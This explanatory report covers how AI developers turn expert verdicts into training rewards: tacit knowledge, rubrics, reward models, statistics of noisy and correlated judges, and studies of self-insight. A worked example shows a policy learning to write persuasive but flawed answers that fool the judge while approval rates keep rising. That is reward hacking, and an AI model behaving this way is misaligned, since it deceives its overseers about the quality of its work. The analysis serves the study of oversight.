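# Overseeing AI on tasks where experts cannot state their own criteria

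## Expert verdicts without stated criteria, and how AI training uses them

An experienced researcher reads two proposals and prefers the second. She can give some reasons, such as its sharper question and better control condition. But she has turned down other proposals with both of those merits, and she cannot fully say what makes this one different. Her preference may still be a good guide to which project will succeed.

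AI developers train models on preferences of this kind. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer gets a score, and an update to the model makes high-scoring answers more likely. Answers to arithmetic problems are easy to score. A research proposal, a piece of clinical advice or a short story has no answer key, so its score has to come, directly or indirectly, from people who can recognize good work. In this report, a verdict is such a person's overall judgment of a piece of work, with or without reasons.

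Experts' verdicts can be quite consistent even when they give little explanation for them. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine-learning experts compared research plans that a language model wrote before and after extra training. They preferred the later plans in 70% of annotations (plus or minus about 5 points) and scored them 7.89 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the earlier plans.

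### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person cannot fully put into words. Michael Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist knows how to keep her balance but may have no idea, or a wrong idea, of how she does it. Medical students learn the symptoms of diseases from textbooks, but they cannot use that knowledge until they have learned to apply it at the bedside with a teacher's guidance. Recognizing a face is an everyday example. British police at the time kept a file of 550 facial features, from which a witness picked the eyes, lips and chin closest to the ones they remembered, but the resulting composite picture served only as one clue among others.

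Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two ways of knowing. We attend to the face as a whole, which he calls focal knowing, while relying on the shape of the eyes and the set of the mouth, which we know only in a subsidiary way. The two kinds of knowing interfere with each other, so a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. A clue also looks different when isolated and no longer works as a clue. If he is right, asking an expert to judge by a list of separate criteria could change the judgment as well as leave things out.

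Polanyi thought that knowledge experts cannot state can sometimes be put into words later. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, though he thought they could never identify all of them. He also cites an experiment by Lazarus and McLeary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but when questioned, they named the wrong ones. The experimenters could tell that the subjects' knowledge was real by checking their reactions against the shocks. Without that outside check, a subject with real knowledge would have looked much like one who was merely nervous.

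In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that skill consists in knowing facts. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent learns to recite them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the maxims would not help, since he would need to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end.

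Philosophers still dispute how much this regress proves. The main reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, is that people often use a fact without first contemplating it, as when someone leaving a room turns the doorknob without a thought, and in such cases the regress never starts. Some philosophers therefore hold that skill is knowledge of facts, grasped in a specially practical way. Critics find "practical way" obscure and suspect that it is just another name for skill. Ryle held that one can always state in principle, even if not in practice, why a skilled person tends to succeed. His point was that a stupid player could have that statement and still play stupidly. Similarly, a written list of the marks of a good proposal may not help a reader who lacks the judgment to apply it.

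Whether the researcher could write down her criteria depends on why she has not. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, thinks that earlier writers, himself included, treated several different obstacles as one. Some knowledge goes unsaid simply because people keep secrets or do not realise that the listener needs telling. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge, and it included much of what the builders of an early type of laser had to learn from one another in person. A patient interviewer could draw out such knowledge, at least a bit at a time.

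Collins distinguishes somatic from collective tacit knowledge. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in what a body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle, and he holds that science can explain it in principle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and a person picks it up by living in the group. Riding in traffic, for example, requires a sense of what other road users will take for granted. Collins says collective tacit knowledge cannot be made explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that a genius might explain it tomorrow. In his example of the master baker, machines can take over much of the baking, but judging how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable depends on collective knowledge.

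Taste in research proposals probably involves little bodily skill and much of the other two kinds. The researcher would say some of what she knows if somebody asked the right question. Some of her knowledge is her field's shared, changing sense of what is worth doing. The three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them, so her difficulty in explaining herself does not show which kind she is using.

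### Three ways to turn a judgment into a reward

Developers have three main ways of getting from human judgment to a score that can train a model. (They call the model in training the policy.)

The first is a verifier, a program that checks work mechanically. An engineer writes unit tests for software or sets up a proof checker for mathematics. The policy writes an answer, the program runs, and the reward is, say, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Somebody has to state the criterion completely, in a formal language, before training begins. A program can check that a proposal's budget adds up, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether the proposal's question is worth asking.

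With a rubric, the criteria can stay in ordinary language. Someone writes a list of them, often with weights, and a second model, the grader, reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. If criterion *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, and *s*ᵢ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it does not, a simple reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Suppose a rubric for proposals gives 3 points for a testable hypothesis, 2 for comparison with a suitable baseline and 1 for a realistic schedule. A proposal that meets the first two criteria earns 5/6, or about 0.83. The criteria are written down, but the grader still has to decide which baselines are suitable and, like Ryle's chess player, may do this well without being able to state the rules behind the decision.

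The research plans mentioned earlier were produced this way. The experts rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan. They also found that the trained model's plans satisfied more of the items, 79.8% against 73.8%, though they marked leniently, passing an item even if the plan addressed it imperfectly. So training on written criteria also improved the experts' overall verdicts on the plans. This is good evidence that the rubrics captured part of what the experts value, but measuring how much the rubrics left out would require a comparison with a model trained on the verdicts themselves.

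That is the third route: a reward model, which learns to predict verdicts. Experts look at pairs of answers and record only which one they prefer. Developers then train a model to give every answer *x* a score *r*(*x*), commonly on the assumption that

P(expert prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 0.85 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 70%, roughly the rate at which the experts chose the trained model's research plans. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible. After that, the reward model can score any number of new answers from the policy without further expert judgments. Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

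Only this last route works without written criteria, which makes it attractive for tacit knowledge. Whatever the experts were responding to ends up in the reward model's weights, where it is about as hard to read as it was in their heads. The danger is that the reward model learns anything that helps predict the verdicts, including influences the experts would reject if they knew of them, such as a preference for confident prose.

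In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly match programs to RLVR, written criteria to reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF, in which a model does the judging), and models trained directly on preferences to RLHF. If the signal is whether a paper becomes well cited, for example, a program might check that the experiments reproduce, a rubric might cover whether the paper compares its results with appropriate baselines, and something like elegance of presentation might be left to the trained model.

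They also argue that the routes are nested. A formula is a special case of text, and text that summarises a set of examples cannot carry more information than the examples do. So in theory, a learner with the raw verdicts should do at least as well as one with the best written summary of them, and a reader of that summary should do at least as well as a program. In practice this requires enough verdicts, because with a few dozen examples a sensible rubric may well beat a reward model that has learned accidental patterns in the data. Spangher and colleagues call the advantage of the directly trained model over the best criteria and programs the articulability gap, and they are careful not to claim that it measures tacit knowledge in Polanyi's or Collins's sense.

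Developers can also mix the routes. The full model in that work reads the text together with its scores on the written criteria.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

The available route depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Many tasks that look crisp include fuzzy decisions. For example, an AI agent that tests another model for bad behaviour runs code and reports results, but it also has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

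The 2026 post *benchmarking real work* uses "fuzzy" a little differently. It calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because nobody can easily check whether the work meets a clear goal. The post argues that fuzzy tasks seldom get into benchmarks because they are hard to grade, so benchmark scores may overstate what models can do in real work. That warning is useful, but the definition combines the difficulty of *stating* what makes an answer right with the difficulty of *judging* whether it is right, and the two matter separately here.

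Bowkis and colleagues distinguish fuzzy tasks that people judge well from those on which human judgment is systematically flawed, which they call hard to supervise. Recognising a bus in a picture belongs to the first group, since almost anyone can do it but almost nobody can specify what arrangement of colours and edges makes it a bus. They put writing in the same group because, they say, human feedback gives a reliable training signal for it. They consider much of research hard to supervise, and argue from this that automated safety research could go wrong without anyone noticing.

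Training on expert verdicts requires telling these two groups apart, because they call for opposite treatment. If choosing between proposals is like spotting a bus, the researcher's inability to state her reasons does no harm, and a developer should collect many of her verdicts and fit a reward model to them. If it is a hard-to-supervise task, training on more of her verdicts only teaches the policy her mistakes more thoroughly. She may be unable to explain her verdicts in either case, so that inability is not evidence for her judgment, though Polanyi showed that it is not evidence against it.

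In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though his group spent a good part of 2025 on them. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which his group has labels do not benefit from reasoning, so its techniques have little to add. He names research taste as something the field may not know how to evaluate reliably. He still expects to get around much of the difficulty by writing rubrics and refining them until they are hard to game, or by letting models try many ideas and filtering the results.

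### Agreement and accuracy

Expert verdicts vary in reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent verdicts are, either across experts or for one expert over time. Validity is how well they track the quality they are meant to measure. People often check reliability and assume validity, because agreement is much easier to measure than accuracy.

Suppose three reviewers all give four proposals the same scores of 9, 7, 4 and 2. A funder funds all four projects, and the quality of the work turns out to be in exactly the reverse order of the scores. All three reviewers were responding to fluent writing, and in this batch the most fluent applicants had the weakest ideas. The scores are perfectly reliable, because the reviewers agree, but their validity is negative, because higher scores went to proposals that produced worse work.

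The reviewers' mistake is a systematic error, meaning that it follows a feature of the work. Adding a hundred reviewers with the same habit would not correct it, and a reward model could predict all their scores perfectly while training a policy to write smoothly. Random errors are unrelated to the proposals, as when one reviewer is tired and another is in a generous mood, and they tend to cancel when averaged over enough scores. A panel that disagrees a good deal can therefore be a better guide, once its scores are pooled, than a panel that agrees.

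Researchers usually report reliability with one of two statistics. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rated, rather than from differences between raters or noise. Kappa is the amount by which raters' agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the largest possible excess: κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. For example, two reviewers who each accept half of all proposals would agree on 50% of them by chance, so if they agree on 75%, kappa is 0.5.

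In the example of the four proposals, the ICC is 1 because the proposals differed in fluency and the ratings reflected that difference accurately. Kappa would also be 1 if each reviewer accepted the top two. Neither formula includes how the projects turned out.

Whole fields have been in the reviewers' position. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, despite a lack of evidence. A survey of physicists in 1880 would have found strong agreement that it existed. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory forced physicists to abandon it. They could correct the mistake because hypotheses in physics are comparatively easy to test. Bowkis and colleagues note that this process works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

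## Mathematical results on errors in expert labels

Some of the expert verdicts used to train a model are likely to be wrong. If the mistakes are random, simple formulas give the number of extra verdicts needed to compensate. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because even an expert who judges five out of six answers correctly can train a policy to write only bad ones.

### Labels that flip at random

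Suppose an expert labels each proposal good (+1) or bad (−1), and each label has the same probability ε of coming out reversed, whatever the proposal contains. Good proposals then receive an average label of

(1 − ε)(+1) + ε(−1) = 1 − 2ε

and bad ones receive −(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.3, the averages are +0.4 and −0.4 instead of +1 and −1. The difference that a learner has to detect has shrunk by a factor of 1 − 2ε, but the scatter of the individual labels has not shrunk with it. Averaging *n* labels reduces scatter only in proportion to √*n*, so the learner needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That is about 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1, six times at 0.3 and 25 times at 0.4. At 0.5 the labels are coin tosses, and no number of them is enough.

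Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a similar result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on recorded choices without a separate reward model. If the policy has *d* adjustable parameters and the data contain *n* comparisons, the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most the order of

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(*d*/*n*)

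To keep this bound fixed as ε rises, *n* must again grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)². The proof covers a simplified kind of policy, and the bound is for the worst case, so actual training may need fewer labels.

Experts can be inconsistent in pairwise choices without making mistakes. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, the formula given earlier for turning scores into choices. Under this model, an expert often reverses her choice when two proposals are about equally good and hardly ever when one is much better. Random flips also affect the easy comparisons. If the true chance of preferring A is *p* and each choice is flipped with probability ε, the recorded chance is ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*. With ε = 0.2, a proposal that ought to win 90% of its comparisons wins 74%. A reward model fitted to those choices without correcting for the flips would still rank the two proposals correctly, but with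 too little confidence, putting them 1.05 points apart instead of 2.20.

A developer who knows ε can remove this distortion by changing the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The usual loss ℓ for a comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. Chowdhury and colleagues replace it with

[(1 − ε) ℓ(recorded choice) − ε ℓ(opposite choice)] / (1 − 2ε)

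Suppose 20% of labels are wrong (ε = 0.2) and the model gives the truly better proposal a 90% chance of being better. The ordinary loss on a clean label would be 0.105. The corrected loss is −0.63 when the label is right and 3.03 when it is wrong, so its average is (0.8 × −0.63) + (0.2 × 3.03), which is also 0.105, apart from rounding. The label errors therefore cancel on average, but the developer still needs more data than with clean labels because the two corrected values are so far apart.

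*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) traces the idea to work on sorting items into two classes, and points out that symmetric flips do not change which model makes the fewest mistakes. If each label is flipped with probability ε, a model's error rate against the flipped labels is ε + (1 − 2ε) times its true error rate, so models keep the same ranking as long as ε is below 0.5. With ε = 0.3, a perfect model agrees with 70% of the labels and a model that is 90% accurate agrees with 66%. But training rarely minimises a simple count of mistakes, and *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) cites a result that even mild symmetric noise can reduce simple linear models to nearly random guessing.

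### Unequal errors and Youden's J

Experts seldom err equally in both directions. A cautious reviewer rejects many good proposals, and a generous one approves many bad ones. Youden's *J* combines the two rates:

*J* = true positive rate − false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of good work that the judge approves, and the false positive rate is the share of bad work that she approves. If approval earns a reward of 1, bad work earns the false positive rate on average and good work earns *J* more. With symmetric flips, *J* is 1 − 2ε. Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers* that training methods that compare each answer with the average of its group subtract the part of the reward that all answers share, which leaves *J* as the strength of the signal.

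A judge can be right most of the time and still have a *J* of zero. If 90% of proposals are good, a reviewer who approves everything is right 90% of the time, but her approvals don't help anyone tell the good proposals from the bad ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens to a policy as *J* changes. They study group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several answers to one prompt, scores them, and makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Let *p* be the probability that the policy writes a bad answer. In the simplest case it changes at the rate

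d*p*/d*t* = −η · (*J* / *s*(*p*)) · *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where η is the learning rate and *s*(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* alone sets the direction. If *J* is above zero, bad answers die out. If it is zero, the policy drifts without improving. A judge who approves 50% of good answers and 60% of bad ones has a *J* of −0.1, and training on her verdicts drives out the good answers. Rad and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained a model to write code.

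Noise that leaves *J* positive therefore changes how fast the policy learns but not what it converges to. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps at *J* = 0.5, whereas the flip formula would require four times as many labels. The figures differ because Rad and colleagues follow the average update, in which random variation has already cancelled out.

The result holds only if the policy sometimes writes a good answer, because otherwise training has nothing to reinforce, however good the judge is. Developers also often penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model, which makes it settle short of perfection, generally closer to where it began when the signal is weak. Most importantly, Rad and colleagues assume that every wrong answer to a prompt has the same chance of approval, whether it is careless or cleverly misleading.

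### Pooling several judges

Hiring more judges is the obvious way to reduce random error. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, holds that if every judge is right more than half the time and they err independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows and approaches certainty. For five judges who are each 70% accurate, the majority is right when at least three of them are:

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 0.84

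The majority vote of nine independent judges who are each right 70% of the time is right about 90% of the time. On questions that mislead most experts, voting makes a panel less accurate than a single judge. If five independent judges are each right 30% of the time, their majority is right only 16% of the time.

Judges who trained together or read the same journals will not err independently. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* verdicts is only as steady as the average of

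*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Five judges with *r* = 0.3 count as about 2.3, and no panel with that correlation can count as more than 1/*r*, or 3.3, however many people join it. The formula describes the variance of the average vote and does not fix how often the majority is right, which depends on how the shared errors fall. In one standard model, the judges err independently on each item, but items vary in difficulty according to a beta distribution. Five judges who are 70% accurate with *r* = 0.3 then have a majority that is right about 74% of the time, compared with 84% if they were independent.

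*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models, from seven developers, that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten AI judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and this discount applies to unanimous votes too.

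Kohli also roughly estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. That comparison probably makes the humans look more independent than they are, because the right answer for each item was the majority view of 100 human annotators, so any mistake that most people share counted as correct.

### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote gives every judge the same weight, but if some judges are better than others, it would help to know which. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each judge's error rates without knowing the right answers. Their example was patient records, where observers make mistakes and nobody knows the true answer. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use the same method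 on preference labels for language models. For verdicts of "approve" or "reject", the method works as follows.

1. Make a first guess at the probability that each item is good, such as the share of judges who approved it.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and calculate each judge's error rates, meaning how often she approves items that are probably good and items that are probably bad.
3. Use the error rates to revise the guesses. Take the overall share of good items and multiply it by each judge's chance of voting as she did if this item were good. Do the same for "bad", and compare the two products.
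4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose half of all items are good, and after a few rounds judge A appears to approve 90% of good items and 10% of bad ones, while B and C each appear to approve 60% of good items and 40% of bad ones. A approves a proposal that B and C reject. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the proposal is good and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is bad. The probability that the proposal is good is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, so A's vote outweighs the other two combined.

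Each repetition fits the votes at least as well as the last, but the process can stop at a solution that is not the best one. According to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, it often estimates some judges' error rates as exactly 0 or 1, which is seldom plausible. The analyst also has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance, because swapping the labels "good" and "bad" throughout would fit the votes equally well.

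The multiplication in step 3 is valid only if the judges' errors are independent given the true answer. If B and C both rejected the proposal because they learned the same prejudice from the same supervisor, the method counts one piece of evidence twice. Step 2 then compounds the error by rating B and C as accurate because they agree with each other, and A as unreliable because A disagrees with them. In Kohli's tests on AI judges, Dawid–Skene was slightly less accurate than a plain majority vote on one set of questions (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly more accurate on another.

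No method that uses only the votes can fully solve this problem. Imagine two panels, each reading a pool in which half the proposals are good. Each member of the first panel recognises a good proposal 90% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time. Members of the second panel respond only to fluent writing. Half the proposals are fluent, fluency is unrelated to quality, and each member detects its presence or absence 90% of the time. Both panels produce the same pattern of votes, with the same rates of approval, agreement and dissent. Dawid–Skene will therefore estimate 90% accuracy for both, although the second panel is right only half the time. Any other method that uses only the votes and finds the right answer for the first panel will make the same error about the second.

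Such methods recover a hidden class that explains why the judges agree, but that class may not be the true one. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, builds on an earlier theorem to show that the methods' estimated error rates will usually be too low. The theorem applies if the judges track the hidden class at least as well as chance and if their votes don't depend on the truth once that class is fixed.

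Spencer's examples show how far the model's estimates can be from the true error rates. Researchers gave 666 people three hearing tests and had a reliable standard for comparison. The first test wrongly reported an impairment in 40.1% of people with normal hearing, but the model estimated this rate at 12.9%. In another study, graduates of the University of Maryland answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade. The model estimated that 2.1% of those who had received one denied it on the first question, but university records showed that 26.2% had. Someone who conceals a bad grade on one question is likely to conceal it on the next, and the model classified these consistent denials as true.

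*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) derives an upper bound on judges' average accuracy from how often they agree, assuming that one judge being right never makes another less likely to be right. For a large panel whose members agree on 75% of proposals, the bound is about 87%, the square root of 0.75. Agreement gives no matching lower bound, because judges can agree and all be wrong, as physicists once were about the aether.

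Statisticians have tried to model the dependence between judges instead of assuming that judges err independently. In simulations with 20 classifiers, the method in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) came close to the best possible accuracy when up to six of them shared errors, but did worse as that group grew. The method needs many independent judges to compare the others with. With few judges, it is also hard to tell which model is right. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that models with different kinds of dependence can fit the data about equally well but give different estimates of the judges' accuracy.

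These methods can still be worth using. A simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that assuming that tests err independently when they don't was still much better than treating a single imperfect test as the truth. According to a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd later found that the choice of model matters little once a small percentage of cases have a reliable answer from outside the tests. For expert verdicts, the nearest equivalent to such an answer is usually an outcome label, which records what later happened to the work.

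### How a policy exploits an accurate judge

Shared bias in a fixed set of labels leads to wrong estimates. It can do more damage in training, because the policy changes the work that the judge sees. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that random error rates stay the same throughout training, but systematic error rates can rise or fall because a policy can learn to write answers that trigger or avoid the error.

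Take a judge who assesses a pool of answers of three kinds. Good answers make up 30% of the pool, and she approves 80% of them. Another 5% are persuasive but flawed, and she approves 90% of those. The remaining 65% are plainly bad, and she approves 10%. Her verdict is right on

(0.30 × 0.8) + (0.05 × 0.1) + (0.65 × 0.9) = 0.83

or 83% of the pool. Her *J* is 0.64, comfortably positive.

Suppose a developer trains a policy that starts by writing answers in these proportions. In each round, the judge approves some of the policy's answers, and the developer retrains the policy to write the three kinds in the same proportions as among the approved answers.

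| Round | Good | Persuasive but flawed | Plainly bad | Approved | *J* | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 35% | 0.64 | 83% |
| 1 | 69% | 13% | 19% | 68% | 0.37 | 73% |
| 2 | 80% | 17% | 3% | 80% | 0.01 | 68% |
| 3 | 81% | 19% | under 1% | 82% | −0.09 | 67% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% | 0% | 84% | −0.10 | 55% |
| 30 | 15% | 85% | 0% | 89% | −0.10 | 20% |
| 50 | 2% | 98% | 0% | 90% | −0.10 | 11% |

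Training works very well for three rounds, as the plainly bad answers disappear and the share of good ones rises from 30% to 81%. The remaining answers are either good, with an 80% chance of approval, or flawed, with a 90% chance. The ratio of flawed to good answers grows by a factor of 9/8 in every round. A policy that fully maximises approval writes only flawed answers, and the judge, whose standards have not changed, judges only 10% of them correctly.

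This agrees with what Rad and colleagues prove about the sign of *J*, when *J* is allowed to change. At the start, most wrong answers are plainly bad and the judge catches them, so her false positive rate is only 16%. By round 3, nearly all the remaining wrong answers fool her, and the rate is 89%. *J* is now below zero, and the share of good answers begins to shrink. A developer watching only the approval rate would see it rise in every round.

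The judge's accuracy on the original pool does not predict this outcome. If the flawed kind of answer had made up 0.5% of the pool instead of 5%, with plainly bad answers in its place, she would have been right 87% of the time, and the policy would have reached the same result about 20 rounds later. If she had approved 70% of the flawed answers instead of 90%, the policy would have ended up giving good answers. The outcome depends on whether the policy can find a kind of bad answer that she approves more often than good ones. Egashira and colleagues likewise conclude from their training experiments that a verifier's overall error rate does not predict the result.

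Adding judges makes the problem harder to see. Suppose five judges with the same approval rates vote independently on each answer. Their majority approves 94% of the good answers, over 99% of the flawed ones and about 1% of the plainly bad ones. The panel is right on 93% of the original pool, ten percentage points more than one judge. But the policy still does best by writing flawed answers, and the panel catches fewer of them than one judge does.

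Limiting how far the policy moves from the starting model helps more. With a penalty of strength β on that movement, the best policy produces each kind of answer in proportion to its starting share times exp(approval rate/β). In this example, β = 0.2 leaves 75% good answers, 20% flawed and 5% plainly bad, while at β = 0.02, 96% of answers are flawed. The weaker penalty gives a higher approval rate, so the developer cannot use that rate to choose β.

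### What the formulas leave open

No theorem can show whether a given expert's mistakes are random or systematic, and most experts probably make both kinds. Asking an expert to judge the same proposals twice helps measure the random mistakes. If she does not recognise the proposals and flips each judgement at random with probability ε, she will contradict herself on a share 2ε(1 − ε) of them, so contradictions on 18% suggest that ε is about 0.1. This test does not detect mistakes that she makes both times. In *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, Pepe and Janes (2007) argue similarly that the case for independent errors in medical tests has to rest partly on a clear definition of the disease and on biological knowledge of how the results arise.

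For experts, the corresponding evidence is knowledge of what sways their verdicts, or a check of those verdicts against outcomes. The developer's choice of which answers to check matters. In the example above, 20 answers from the original pool would include one persuasive but flawed answer on average, while 20 that the policy wrote after round 30 would include 17.

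## Experiments on whether experts can state their criteria

Asking experts is the obvious way to learn what influences their judgments. Psychologists have tested how well this works by setting up judgments whose causes they could control or estimate, then comparing those causes with the explanations people gave.

### Explanations that miss the cause

In one study from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

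People also named factors that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it increased the impact.

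Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their judgments by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a judgment. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long application for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how details of that kind would affect someone's ratings.

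For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated .94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated .98. For likability, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports correlated only −.31, .14 and .11 with the true effects, and the outsiders did about as badly. The reports and the guesses closely resembled each other on all four qualities. The readers seemed to rely on common beliefs about what affects such ratings, which happened to be right about intelligence.

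Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a person's explanation of their own judgment shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This is a useful standard for expert reviewers. A reviewer who says she preferred one of two proposals for its sharper question may be right, but anyone in her field might have given the same reason without reading either proposal.

These studies used passers-by and students, not experts, and Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also asked for explanations only after the judgment, and acknowledged that people might do better if interrupted midway or coached to observe their own thinking.

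In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) also point out that position itself may not have caused the choices in the stockings study. People may have examined the stockings from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it seemed as good as the last. A commentary published with their article adds that identical stockings gave people no good reason to report, so any reason they offered was bound to be wrong. An expert comparing two proposals usually has real differences to respond to. But the women who read the job application also had real differences to respond to, and they still misjudged most of the effects.

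### Comparing stated weights with choices

An experimenter cannot easily vary everything that matters to an expert. Policy capturing avoids this by estimating the expert's criteria from many of her past judgments. Suppose a reviewer scores 100 proposals, each of which already has ratings for novelty, feasibility and the applicant's track record. A researcher fits the equation

verdict = *b*₀ + *b*₁(novelty) + *b*₂(feasibility) + *b*₃(track record)

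and compares the fitted weights with the ones the reviewer says she uses. (The lens model extends this by also comparing the fitted weights with what predicts the true outcome.) If she says that novelty matters most but *b*₃ is by far the largest weight, she may be mistaken about her own policy.

*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) tracked which pieces of information 30 British family doctors looked at while deciding whether to prescribe. The doctors' ratings of how much each piece influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not of what their decisions depended on. They may have known what they paid attention to without knowing how much it affected their decisions. Similarly, a reviewer who always reads the methods section first might sincerely call methods her main criterion, even if her scores hardly vary with the quality of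 the methods.

People may know more about their judgment policies than they can state. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that people could recognise their own policy among other people's even though they stated it poorly. Recognising a policy is easier than stating it, since one unusual weight might be enough to identify it. The result may not extend to every profession. When 32 family doctors tried to pick out their own policies from a set that included their colleagues', they were no better at finding the policy they had stated than the one researchers had derived from their decisions.

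The fitted weights can also be wrong. Rakow (2014) explains in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that these studies compare two attempts to recover an expert's policy, one by statistics and one by asking the expert. If applicants with strong track records also tend to write novel proposals, the regression cannot reliably separate the reviewer's preference for one from a preference for the other. The reviewer may also be using a rule that does not fit the equation, such as rejecting anything infeasible and ranking the rest by novelty.

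*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people knew how they made choices much better than most earlier studies had suggested. Older studies assumed that everyone used a full weighted sum of the attributes, but this one allowed for shortcuts. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, or between pairs of films, with nine attributes varying each time. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts. Only 40% had used the full weighted sum.

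Stated and fitted weights had average correlations of .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 in the study of films. Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute. When such people were excluded from all three studies, the averages were still .75, .82 and .52. Participants were less accurate about their method of choosing. Only 35% to 47% identified it completely, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

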